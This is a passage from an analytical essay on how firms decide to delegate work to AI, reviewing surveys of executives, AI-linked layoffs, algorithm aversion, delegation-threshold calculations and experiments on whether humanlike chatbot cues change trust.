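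Learning therefore changes p, the firm's estimate of the AI system's success rate, while competition changes the firm's finances. Menkhoff found, for example, that firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had adopted it. If such price cuts lowered the value of a successful task from 10 to 8 in the invented example from the first section, the staff's work would be worth only 0.04 per task instead of 2. But the delegation threshold would stay at about 0.94, and a system that succeeds 90 percent of the time would lose an average of 3.8 per task.

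The firm in this example now badly needs to cut costs, but it has no better reason than before to use that system. Its executives over-delegate if they treat the need for savings as evidence that AI will deliver them.

Learning and competition are hard to tell apart in the data. A monopolist can learn from firms in the same line of business elsewhere but has no rivals to fear, so the competition channel should be stronger where many firms share a market. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern. Each extra point of expected domestic investment added 0.80 points in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, although they warn that the first estimate is unreliable. In the Italian experiment, the effect on robotics plans was if anything larger in concentrated markets, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that competition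 is unlikely to be the only mechanism.

Learning from rivals can also lead firms to delegate too much. A firm that sees a competitor invest in AI usually cannot tell whether the competitor has tested the system or only hopes it will improve. If many firms invest on hope, each can mistake the others' investments for evidence that the AI works, and they can adopt it more widely than anyone's measurements support.

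### Job cuts that come before results

The most striking evidence that firms act on hope is a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries, reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026). Work Forward's newsletter article *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* gives the main figures. In anticipation of AI, 39 percent had made low to moderate cuts in headcount, 21 percent had made large cuts, and another 29 percent were hiring fewer people. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put into use.

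Davenport and Srinivasan founded the Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm that helps organisations get more value from AI, and its partner Scaled Agile provides a system for AI transformation. Both organisations benefit if executives conclude that they are managing AI badly. The title of the Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) also overstates the contrast. The ratio of thirty apparently comes from dividing the 60 percent who made any cut in anticipation by the 2 percent who made a large cut after implementation. The ratio is about ten if only large cuts are compared.

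Even a ratio of ten would support the view that firms make decisions before they see results. But the survey relies on executives' own accounts of their motives, and these figures do not show whether AI took over the work of the people who left. We therefore cannot tell how many of the cuts led to over-delegation.

Surveys by central banks and universities give a much calmer picture. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Teams from Macquarie University in Australia, the Atlanta Fed and the central banks of Britain and Germany (AI News, 2026) collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026 (NBER, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*). Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. For the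 next three years, they predicted, on average, a 1.4 percent gain in productivity and a 0.7 percent fall in employment.

These executives expect more from AI than they have seen from it so far. But they forecast a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over three years, which is modest and gives little sign that the average firm is irrationally optimistic.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 734 American executives, most of them chief financial officers. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta ran the main survey near the end of 2025. Half of the executives said AI would replace no roles at their company, and 44 percent described some replacement. Their answers imply that AI would reduce employment in 2026 by about 500,000 jobs, or less than 0.4 percent, with the losses concentrated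 in large companies.

When Baslandze and colleagues asked the same executives how much AI had raised output per worker, the answers were higher than the gains calculated from the executives' own figures for revenue and employment. The researchers think the likely reason is that better workflows take time to produce sales. As support, they point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those calculated for 2026. However, the 2026 figures are the executives' own forecasts, so the same gap would appear if executives overrated AI's effect.

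The finding that 60 percent of executives cut jobs in anticipation of AI is hard to reconcile with the finding that nine in ten reported no effect on employment. The surveys asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap. An executive who cut staff in the hope of future AI might truthfully answer that AI itself had changed nothing. The samples probably differ too. In the Return on AI Institute's survey, 90 percent of organisations said they already got value from AI, so the survey may have reached unusually committed users. The larger official surveys are a better guide to ordinary firms, and cuts on the scale that Davenport and Srinivasan describe may be common only among a narrower group.

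The research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reports that 80 percent of the companies had reduced their workforce and that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. Zepeda (2026), in *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say*, reports that all the companies were already deploying AI agents or other automation, and that those that cut the most staff had nearly the same returns as those that cut the least.

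A company that cut jobs because AI had replaced the work should have lower costs, so Gartner's result is some evidence that many cuts came too early. The returns may also be missing because layoffs in the name of AI damage morale and so offset the expected gains, as Ma (2026) suggests in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*. But companies did not cut jobs at random, and struggling ones may have cut more than healthy ones, which would hide a real benefit. And if every company had cut exactly as much as suited it, the heavy cutters would not necessarily do better than the rest.

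### Layoffs with AI as the excuse

Some of these cuts may have little to do with AI. Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times*, quoted by Work Forward, observes that blaming AI for layoffs sounds better than admitting that the company wants to protect its profit margins. According to Charter, Nicholas Bloom, who worked on *Firm Data on AI*, thinks that interest rates, tariffs and pressure on technology companies to meet quarterly earnings targets explain recent layoffs better than AI does. In his data, 5 percent of executives said that AI had reduced their headcount, and 4 percent said that AI had increased it.

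The breadth of the cuts supports his view. S&P Global found that 994 of the 1,200 large listed companies in its index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and concluded that AI alone cannot be responsible. Orgvue, a software vendor, linked 73 percent of the corporate transformations it studied to traditional operational changes such as cutting costs and simplifying the organisation. These findings don't prove that any particular company lied about its reasons, and a company can want both to save money and to use AI.

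If a company uses AI only as an excuse for a layoff, it has not over-delegated, because the work goes to the remaining staff or stops. Such layoffs would weaken the argument about expectations as much as the argument about humanlikeness, because both would be explaining something that happened less often than the headlines suggest. However, these layoffs can still lead to over-delegation later, if managers who still have the work to do give it to whatever system is available, even an untested one.

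Executives may also have personal reasons to move early. Work Forward cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 604 chief executives in which half believed their jobs depended on getting AI right by 2026. A chief executive who delays and falls behind may be fired, while one who moves early and fails can point out that other firms did the same. A chief executive in that position could approve a project knowing that the system is not reliable enough. That decision would not require a mistaken belief about AI, so making the system less humanlike would not change it.

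### Founders who agree about AI and still delegate differently

In *Delegating to AI*, Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) directly studied how beliefs about performance affect delegation. Their subjects were 199 founders of North American technology startups, who can usually turn their own opinions into company policy. The companies had 16 employees on average, and two-thirds offered a product or service that included generative AI. These figures come from Buteau's summary of the working paper.

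The founders estimated how often AI could answer customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person. They then rated how likely they would be to give this work to a person alone (42.2 percent on average), a person working with AI (74.2 percent), and AI alone (39.3 percent). Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly showed each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance, and measured the founders' beliefs and preferences afterward.

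Founders who saw the optimistic information rated AI's performance about 5 points higher than other founders did and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone. If the information worked only by changing this belief, then beliefs matter a good deal, because each extra point in the rating made founders roughly 0.8 points more willing to delegate. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people at first expected the named assistant to solve 14 points more of the easy problems than the black box. At the same rate, a persona that raised founders' expectations by 14 points would make them about 11 points more willing to delegate. Founders who build AI products would probably raise their expectations by less.

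Yet founders with similar beliefs about AI's performance still differed widely in their willingness to delegate. Among those who thought AI matched a skilled person on about half of all inquiries, some would let it work alone and others would not. Even after founders received the new information, their beliefs about performance explained less than half of these differences.

Under the threshold rule, two founders could both believe that a system succeeds 95 percent of the time, choose differently and both be right, because the threshold is higher for the founder with more to lose from a bad answer. Buteau mentions brand damage, customer relationships and loss of visibility into the work as possible reasons for caution. Founders' answers to hypothetical questions are also noisy, which makes beliefs look less important than they are.

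This limits every theory that explains delegation through beliefs about performance, including projection and learning from rivals. Even a complete account of why executives overrate AI would leave much of the variation in delegation unexplained. The competition channel avoids the problem because a firm can follow its rivals without changing its opinion of the technology. The second route from the first section also avoids it, since there a humanlike system makes people check its work less without changing their estimate of its reliability. The unexplained differences among founders might come from stakes, competitive pressure or how comfortable they feel with a machine that talks, but the experiment cannot show which.

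Colaiacovo and Koning also show that AI has helped some companies much more than others. When they asked how many more employees a company would need to do the same work without AI, the average answer was 55 percent more, but the median was 17 percent and the most common answer was none. A founder who hears about the average, or about the most successful companies, could easily expect too much of AI.

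### When acting early is rational

Firms can be right to make decisions about AI before they see results. A company choosing its staff for the next three years should consider what AI will be able to do in those years, and recent progress has been very fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which people were paid to do, at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

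An executive who relied only on measured performance in late 2025 would have concluded that AI could do almost none of this work. A year later, that conclusion was badly out of date, and those who had expected rapid progress were right about the direction. By this standard, the executives who forecast a 1.4 percent productivity gain over three years may well have been too cautious.

Still, the best system fails on more than half of the projects, and an average over freelance projects is weak evidence about a particular firm's invoices or insurance claims. Expected progress is also a weaker reason to delegate now than it first appears. Suppose the system in the invented example succeeds 90 percent of the time this year and 97 percent from next year on. Compared with using its staff, the firm loses 4 per task by delegating this year and gains 3 per task after that. If it waits a year to switch,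 it avoids the loss and still gets the later gain.

Waiting is no longer the obvious choice when a firm cannot switch quickly. If staff need months to learn how to work with AI agents, the firm should start before the agents are ready, perhaps on work where errors do little harm. The same reasoning applies to hiring. When someone leaves, the firm may need years to recover the cost of recruiting and training a successor, but may need that person for only one year. This makes hiring fewer people, as 29 percent of executives were doing, easier to defend than making large cuts, as 21 percent had done. A firm that lays off experienced staff bears the consequences immediately and may be unable to get them back if progress is slower than it hoped.

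An early decision to delegate is over-delegation only if its underlying forecast of AI's reliability was unreasonable when the firm made it, or if the firm could have waited without losing much. None of the surveys include dated forecasts from executives of how reliable AI would become at their own tasks, so they don't show which firms planned ahead and which were too optimistic.

### Where the expectations come from

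Competition can spread an expectation from one firm to another, but it cannot explain why the first firm had it. In the experiments, researchers supplied the news about rivals. In the surveys, executives reported their expectations, but nobody asked what had convinced them. Two likely sources of these expectations are vendors' claims and the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux describe.

*Firm Data on AI* reports that more than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. That is enough time to see a chatbot write a good memo or explain a contract, but hardly enough to learn how often it gets a customer's refund wrong. Executives may therefore know AI mostly from the tasks where it seems most human.

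If a system's humanlikeness gives the first firms to adopt it too favourable an impression, competition could spread the mistake to firms whose own executives have barely used the technology. Those firms would truthfully say that they were following their rivals, and an experiment like the one by Baumann and colleagues would show an effect of competition. To find out whether humanlikeness started the process, researchers would have to study the firms that moved first and vary how human the system seemed to the people who chose it.

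## The case that firms delegate too little

Many researchers who study how people take advice from machines worry that firms delegate too little, keeping work with their staff even when an AI system would clear the delegation threshold. This is the opposite of the mistake that projection and competition are said to cause. If delegating too little is the more common mistake, making AI seem more like a colleague might do firms more good than harm.

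### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The debate goes back to *Algorithm Aversion*, in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies of forecasting. Participants watched a statistical algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

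Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), by contrast, found that members of the public followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, and called this algorithm appreciation. Participants made estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, before receiving the advice. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than the public did, which made them less accurate.

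The two results are compatible because only the people who avoided algorithms had watched them fail. People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is a stranger's judgement or their own. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

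All this evidence concerns individuals. If it carries over to firms, under-use should be most common among experienced staff who have seen a system make mistakes, and over-delegation among people who have seen only a good demonstration. If people forgive a person's mistake more easily than a machine's, a humanlike presentation might also keep them using a good system after it errs. The parenting-chatbot experiment suggests a limit to this, since people are put off by mistakes that no sensible person would make.

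### Workers who avoid AI when others can see it

According to *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), field studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts suggest that professionals under-use algorithmic recommendations. The usual explanation is overconfidence, but Almog tested whether workers avoid AI because of how using it makes them look.

He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After a worker chose a category, an AI system recommended one. If the two differed, the worker could switch to the AI's answer or keep their own. The workers knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. They also knew that a human-resources specialist would rate them, and that the ratings would influence who got a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For the rest, the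 specialist also saw how often they had switched.

| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers who knew that the specialist could see their AI use did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Their results were about what they would have been if they had ignored some of its advice at random. Yet the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same AI, and the workers knew this. Some workers were also told that the specialist had been assured of their good record, but this made no difference.

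Almog later asked some of the workers to rate one another. On average, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use. By that standard, the workers whose AI use was visible had overreacted. They switched 4.3 percentage points less often, which would have raised their rating by about 1.5 points, but the lost accuracy would have lowered it by 2.7 points.

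Visibility accounts for only part of the under-use. Workers got 55 percent of the images right before they saw any advice, and accepting every recommendation would have raised their accuracy to 85 percent. Even those whose AI use was private fell 5.9 points short of that, more than twice the loss from visibility. The firm would have got better results by delegating the whole task. This also casts doubt on founders' preference for having a person work with AI. Almog cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that such combinations are especially likely to disappoint in decision tasks and where the AI alone outperforms people.

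### Why workers expect a penalty

Managers seem to think less of employees who use AI. Samuel Meyers and colleagues tested this in six studies, published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 392 full-time managers supervised real workers who had written a social media post. The managers never saw the post, but they learned whether detection software had classified it as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised. They then decided whether to believe the worker's report of how long it had taken.

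Managers had a 68 percent chance of relying on a worker's report of working time when the worker had written the post unaided, 24 percent when AI had written it, and 11 percent when the worker had plagiarised it. These figures measure trust in the worker's honesty, not in the quality of AI's work. A manager who relied on an honest report earned $1.50, one who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing, and one who paid to check earned $1.00. Relying therefore earned more on average than checking only if the report had more than a two-thirds chance of being honest. A worker who used AI may have finished in a minute and had more room to exaggerate, so some of the extra suspicion may have been sensible.

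But the loss of trust also appeared in ordinary survey questions, and it remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was. Managers who used AI themselves also trusted the worker less. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI*, reports that the loss of trust occurs even at workplaces that encourage AI. According to Dolan's fuller account, however, the loss was statistically insignificant only where an explicit policy encouraged AI use, and even there a smaller loss may remain.

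*The transparency dilemma*, a 2025 paper by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, found a similar loss of trust in 13 experiments when people disclosed that they had used AI. They write, in a passage quoted by Glessmer (2025), that people trust someone who uses AI for a task even less than they trust an AI agent doing the task alone. If so, employees may hide their use of a helpful AI tool even from a manager who would be willing to have it do their whole job.

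Some workplaces reward the opposite behaviour. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees feel pressure to use AI even when it slows them down. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* covers research that found penalties for workers who overrode AI even when they knew better. The wish to look good can therefore increase the use of AI as well as reduce it, because people do what they think their employer wants to see, which may have little to do with how reliable the system is.

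### Managers who slow adoption down

Middle managers can also hold back AI that their executives want. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. Each watched a video of about two minutes that presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

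The video about displacement lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. They also planned for fewer staff, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not simply choosing people over machines. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, perhaps because more than 70 percent of managers already had a positive view of AI and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly.

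After seeing evidence that AI can replace workers, managers came to see smaller benefits and greater risks in using it. If anything, such evidence shows that AI can do the work, so a manager who cared only about reliability should have become more willing to use it. One possible reason for the opposite reaction is that a supervisor would have to dismiss people and might lose influence, while the firm would keep the savings. In that case, the firm could delegate too little even if everyone in it judged the system correctly.

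However, Merritt and colleagues measured managers' intentions immediately after a short video, not what they later did. They also did not test whether AI would have done the work well, so some of the caution may have prevented bad decisions. A Gallup survey suggests that lukewarm support from managers is common in practice. Among employees of organisations that had begun to introduce AI, only 28 percent strongly agreed that their manager actively supported their team's use of it.

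### Mollick's calculation

*Management as AI superpower*, an article by Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, makes the practical case for managing AI as one manages people. Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, asked students, mostly working professionals on an executive MBA course, to create a startup in four days with the help of AI. Few had ever written code. He estimates that they got about ten times further than earlier students had in a whole semester, and he attributes this to their experience of defining tasks and judging results.

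Mollick's rule for when to delegate uses three quantities: the time a person would need to do the task (H), the probability that the AI's work is good enough (p), and the time needed to instruct the AI, wait for it and check the result (A). If the AI's work isn't good enough, the person does the task after all. The average time saved is then

pH − A,

which is positive when p is greater than A/H.

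Mollick's figures come from GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI with experienced professionals on tasks from their own occupations. The professionals took an average of seven hours per task, and checking the AI's work took an hour. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, matched or beat them 72 percent of the time. A person has to spend seven hours redoing each of the other 28 percent, which averages 1.96 hours across all tasks. With the hour of checking, the total is 2.96 hours, about four hours less than doing the task without AI. Mollick puts the saving at three hours because he also counts the time spent writing instructions, which must be about an hour.

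If instructing and checking took two hours, the AI would save time at any success rate above 2/7, or 29 percent. The invented example in the first section had a threshold of 94 percent. The thresholds differ so much mainly because Mollick's calculation assumes that the check finds every failure, so a failure only wastes time. The next table drops that assumption. It assumes that unchecked work takes one hour of instruction and that a person would do the task properly.

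| How well the person checks | Working time saved per task | Tasks with an undetected failure | Cost per undetected failure that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every failure | 3.0 hours | 0% | None occur |
| Misses one failure in ten | 3.2 hours | 2.8% | 116 hours |
| Misses half | 4.0 hours | 14% | 29 hours |
| Does not check | 6.0 hours | 28% | 21 hours |

When people check AI work less carefully, they redo less of the bad work, so the measured saving grows. A firm that judges its AI programme by hours saved would therefore see careless review as progress. If a colleague will rewrite a draft anyway, an undetected failure might add only an hour or two of work, and even delegating without checks makes sense. In a contract or a safety report, one failure could easily add more than 116 hours.

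The 72 percent is how often judges thought the AI's work at least as good as an expert's, on tasks that OpenAI selected, so it doesn't measure reliability in the sense used here either. A firm may be able to use work that judges rated below the expert's, and it may have particular needs that even work rated equal doesn't meet. Still, the calculation is a good argument against refusing AI merely because it often fails, since a firm can gain from such a system when a task takes a long time to do and little time to check.

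### Which management habits carry over

Mollick observes that many professions already have documents for telling someone else what to do, from software requirements to military orders, and that these work well as instructions for AI. These documents state the goal, the limits of the delegated authority, what a finished result looks like and what to check before handing it over. People can write such instructions without thinking of the AI as a person. Mollick's class had no comparison group and did not test whether thinking of AI as a colleague helped students beyond giving clear instructions and reviewing the results.

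Other management habits depend on facts about people. A manager who sees an employee do difficult work well can reasonably stop checking their simple work. Doing the same with AI would be human projection. Mollick notes that users cannot reliably tell which complex tasks AI will do well or badly.

AI agents also learn differently from employees. An employee who hears about a mistake will usually try to avoid it next time, so a manager can supervise less over time. An AI agent may repeat the mistake in the next session unless someone adds the correction to its instructions or stored records. A new version of the underlying model can also behave differently, so the firm has to retest work it had stopped checking.

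Comparing AI agents to employees may mislead managers most about sanctions. If a manager checks one expense claim in ten, employees have a reason to be honest in all ten, because they don't know which one will be checked. Checking a tenth of an AI agent's work helps estimate its error rate, but it gives the agent no comparable fear of losing its job. If the firm corrects only the errors in that sample, nine-tenths of the errors go through. A manager who applies what is normally good practice for supervising people could therefore check far too little.

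### Both mistakes in one firm

A firm can delegate too much on some tasks and too little on others. Using the figures from the first section, suppose a firm has two equally common kinds of task. The AI system would succeed at 97 percent of the first kind and 90 percent of the second, while staff succeed at 98 percent of both. The firm should delegate the first kind, earning 5 per task, and leave the second to its staff, earning 2 per task. If it does the reverse, it earns 2 per task on the first kind and loses 2 per task on the second. AI does half the work in both cases, but the correct division earns 7 for each pair of tasks and the reverse earns nothing. A survey that measures only how much AI a firm uses would not detect this difference.

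Seniority can divide a firm in a similar way. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that in a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 percent of other employees. The survey measured stated trust, and some of the executives may be right to defer to AI. But because executives spend little time using AI, they may approve an agent for a task it does badly, while their staff avoid AI, or hide that they use it, on tasks it does well.

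When employees hide their AI use, both mistakes can last longer. Employees who use AI every day are the most likely to know where it works in their firm and where it fails. If they would lose their manager's trust by admitting they use it, they have good reason to keep that knowledge to themselves. Executives then have to decide what to delegate based on demonstrations and news of what other firms are doing.

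## Do humanlike cues change reliance or only impressions?

The AI systems executives see in product demonstrations often have a name, a voice or a friendly manner. If these cues make people act on a system's output when they otherwise wouldn't, over-delegation can start with how a vendor presents its product. If the cues only change how people describe the system, competition and expected progress become more likely explanations for over-delegation. And if firms delegate too little, cues that increased reliance could help. The evidence comes from individuals who answered for themselves or played a role, not from managers deciding for a firm.

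### The older view that humanlike design raises trust

For years, many researchers expected humanlike design to raise trust. In an experiment on driverless cars, Waytz and colleagues (2014) gave some cars a name, a gender and a human voice. People in those cars reported more trust than people in the same car without these features, according to Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*. Pak and colleagues (2012) found that people trusted a diabetes app more when it showed a picture of a doctor instead of gears. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) cites a 2021 meta-analysis of human-robot studies by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch among the work linking humanlikeness to greater trust.

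These findings are now mostly of historical interest. A voice adds a lot to a car with no other human features, but a modern chatbot already converses like a person before anyone names it. The diabetes study did not isolate the effect of humanlikeness, because its picture of a doctor also suggested medical expertise.

The older studies also relied heavily on what people said about their own trust. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of trust and the "uncanny valley", the unease that people can feel at something almost but not quite human. Most of the studies used still images or hypothetical scenarios, and most measured trust by asking participants about it. Alipour and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which participants reported more trust in an agent that looked more human. But when they had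 to use its advice, its appearance made no difference, and the quality of the advice mattered most.

### A chatbot made more or less human

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, by Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, tested the older view with a modern chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants knew they were talking to AI and chatted with it in their own language for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food.

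In the first study, the chatbot had no added humanlike features, yet 68 percent of the 1,100 participants found it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what made it seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23 percent its response speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

In the second study, the researchers used these answers to make the chatbot more or less humanlike for 2,400 people in six countries. They varied its design and sociability independently, which produced four versions. The more humanlike design had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and an uneven response speed. Sociability meant warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions.

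People rated the chatbot with both design and sociability cues 0.386 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the version with neither, a difference of about a tenth of the scale's range. Design alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181. None of the changes significantly affected how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was. People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version, so a persona may increase use even if it does not make a system seem more capable.

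Trust did not rise in the sample as a whole, whether measured by participants' answers or by a game played for money. Each participant received 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Participants gained from sending points only if the AI returned more than a third of the tripled amount.

The average amounts people sent to the most and least humanlike versions of the chatbot differed by 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.20 standard deviations. With a difference that large, about 58 percent of the people with the more humanlike chatbot would have sent more than the other group's average. Firms close to the delegation threshold could still react to a smaller effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large general effect of humanlikeness on trust.

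The game's implications for delegation are less clear. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so sending it points meant expecting it to be generous, whereas a manager who hands invoices to an AI is relying on its accuracy. A participant could even send nothing because they thought the AI was extremely capable. The unchanged competence ratings are therefore more relevant to delegation, although they record only an impression.

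The effects also differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design raised people's reported trust, while in Japan the version with humanlike design but little sociability lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these results exploratory, with good reason. They made 108 estimates (three versions, six outcomes and six countries), and about five would look significant by chance if there were no real effects. Only about 100 people saw each version in each country. The results give a multinational firm reason to doubt that a persona works the same way in every office, but the data are too limited to guide decisions about where to use one.

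All participants used the same fluent model, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a persona to a system many people already find humanlike.

### Trust and risk in financial advice

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao studied investment advice, where people have more to lose than in a chat about food. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings and then rate, on seven-point scales, how humanlike it was, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. They distinguished cognitive trust, which is confidence in an adviser's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which depends on warmth and goodwill.

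They conclude that seeing the chatbot as humanlike lowers perceived risk by raising trust. People who rated it one point more humanlike scored 0.218 points higher on cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the indirect, or mediated, effect:

0.218 × (−0.320) = −0.070.

However, among people with the same level of cognitive trust, each point of humanlikeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. The overall association is the sum of the two:

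0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084.

So people who found the chatbot more humanlike thought its advice slightly riskier, not safer.

The pattern depended on people's self-reported knowledge of finance. Among those with little knowledge, the indirect association through cognitive trust was −0.093 per point of humanlikeness, and the direct association was indistinguishable from zero. Among those with more knowledge, the indirect association shrank to −0.060 and the direct association rose to 0.161. A humanlike impression may therefore reassure novices a little, while people who know the subject seem, if anything, more wary.

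The word "effect" is misleading here, because the experiment did not produce these differences in perceived humanlikeness and trust. Reani and colleagues randomly varied the chatbot's photo, name and writing style, but could not randomly assign how human people found it or how much they trusted it. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI, or who rates everything highly, will score high on both. Trust may even come first, if people describe a chatbot as humanlike because its advice impressed them. Mediation analysis relies on the assumption that such explanations do not account for the result.

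An experiment that randomises the cues and then records what people do avoids this assumption. Randomising spreads enthusiasts and sceptics roughly evenly across the groups, and whether people follow advice does not depend on how generously they fill in a questionnaire. Reani and colleagues did not measure behaviour, but they compared two kinds of trust across the eight versions of the chatbot and found no significant difference in either.

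That comparison does not rule out a small effect. The most humanlike version scored 0.572 points higher for humanlikeness than the most machinelike one. If each point raised cognitive trust by 0.218, trust should have been about 0.12 points higher with the most humanlike version. With roughly 157 people per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Even if the mediation account is correct, the whole set of humanlike cues would have raised cognitive trust by only about a seventh of a standard deviation.

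### Voice, warmth and product descriptions

Adding a voice had a clearer effect on beliefs about accuracy. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, 2,165 American adults asked a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers, but some also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. The voice made the system seem more human and its answers more accurate.

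This is some of the best evidence that a humanlike cue can raise people's estimates of a system's reliability without any change in the system. But hearing an answer while reading it may make it easier to follow, so humanlikeness may not fully explain the effect. The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or whether they intended to check the answers elsewhere. If people act on these intentions, a voice might make an answer seem more reliable without making people less careful.

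In the experiment, people who found the chatbot more humanlike also rated it as more trustworthy, but random variation again did not reproduce the correlation. The voice made the chatbot seem more humanlike but had no detectable effect on its trustworthiness ratings. Surveys that find more trust among people who see AI as humanlike are therefore weak evidence that giving AI a persona will increase trust.

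The researchers also varied whether the chatbot referred to itself as "I" or "the system". This had no general effect, but "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues used the same two cues in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026). They found that a voice made the chatbot seem more humanlike and more accurate to every generation from Gen Z to Baby Boomers, though Gen Z gave lower ratings on both measures throughout.

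Friendliness can raise stated trust, but competence raises it far more. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, instructed a chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and competence, and had 58 people, mostly young adults, try every combination. The changes in their ratings from the lowest level to the highest, on seven-point scales, were:

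| What the researchers raised | Perceived humanlikeness | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |

Competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, and it had no detectable effect on whether the chatbot seemed human. This only partly eases the worry about over-delegation, because the least competent version had instructions to perform badly, so users could probably see that its answers were poor. A manager would have no such warning of a plausible mistake in a contract, and warmth may then affect trust more.

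People in firms may also form an opinion of a product from its description, before they use it. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) asked 954 participants to choose between pairs of AI products, one described in humanlike language and the other not. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants picked the one described in humanlike language in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51 percent), which was not a statistically significant preference. With so many choices, a strong general preference would very likely have shown up in the results.

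Some products were exceptions. Participants preferred humanlike descriptions of personal assistants in both of the paper's studies, which used different types of humanlike wording. For drones, they preferred the plainer description in the first study but showed no clear preference in the second. People may like humanlike language when a person would traditionally do the job, but the researchers compared too few products to establish this. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants didn't have to buy the products or live with their mistakes.

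### Following AI advice

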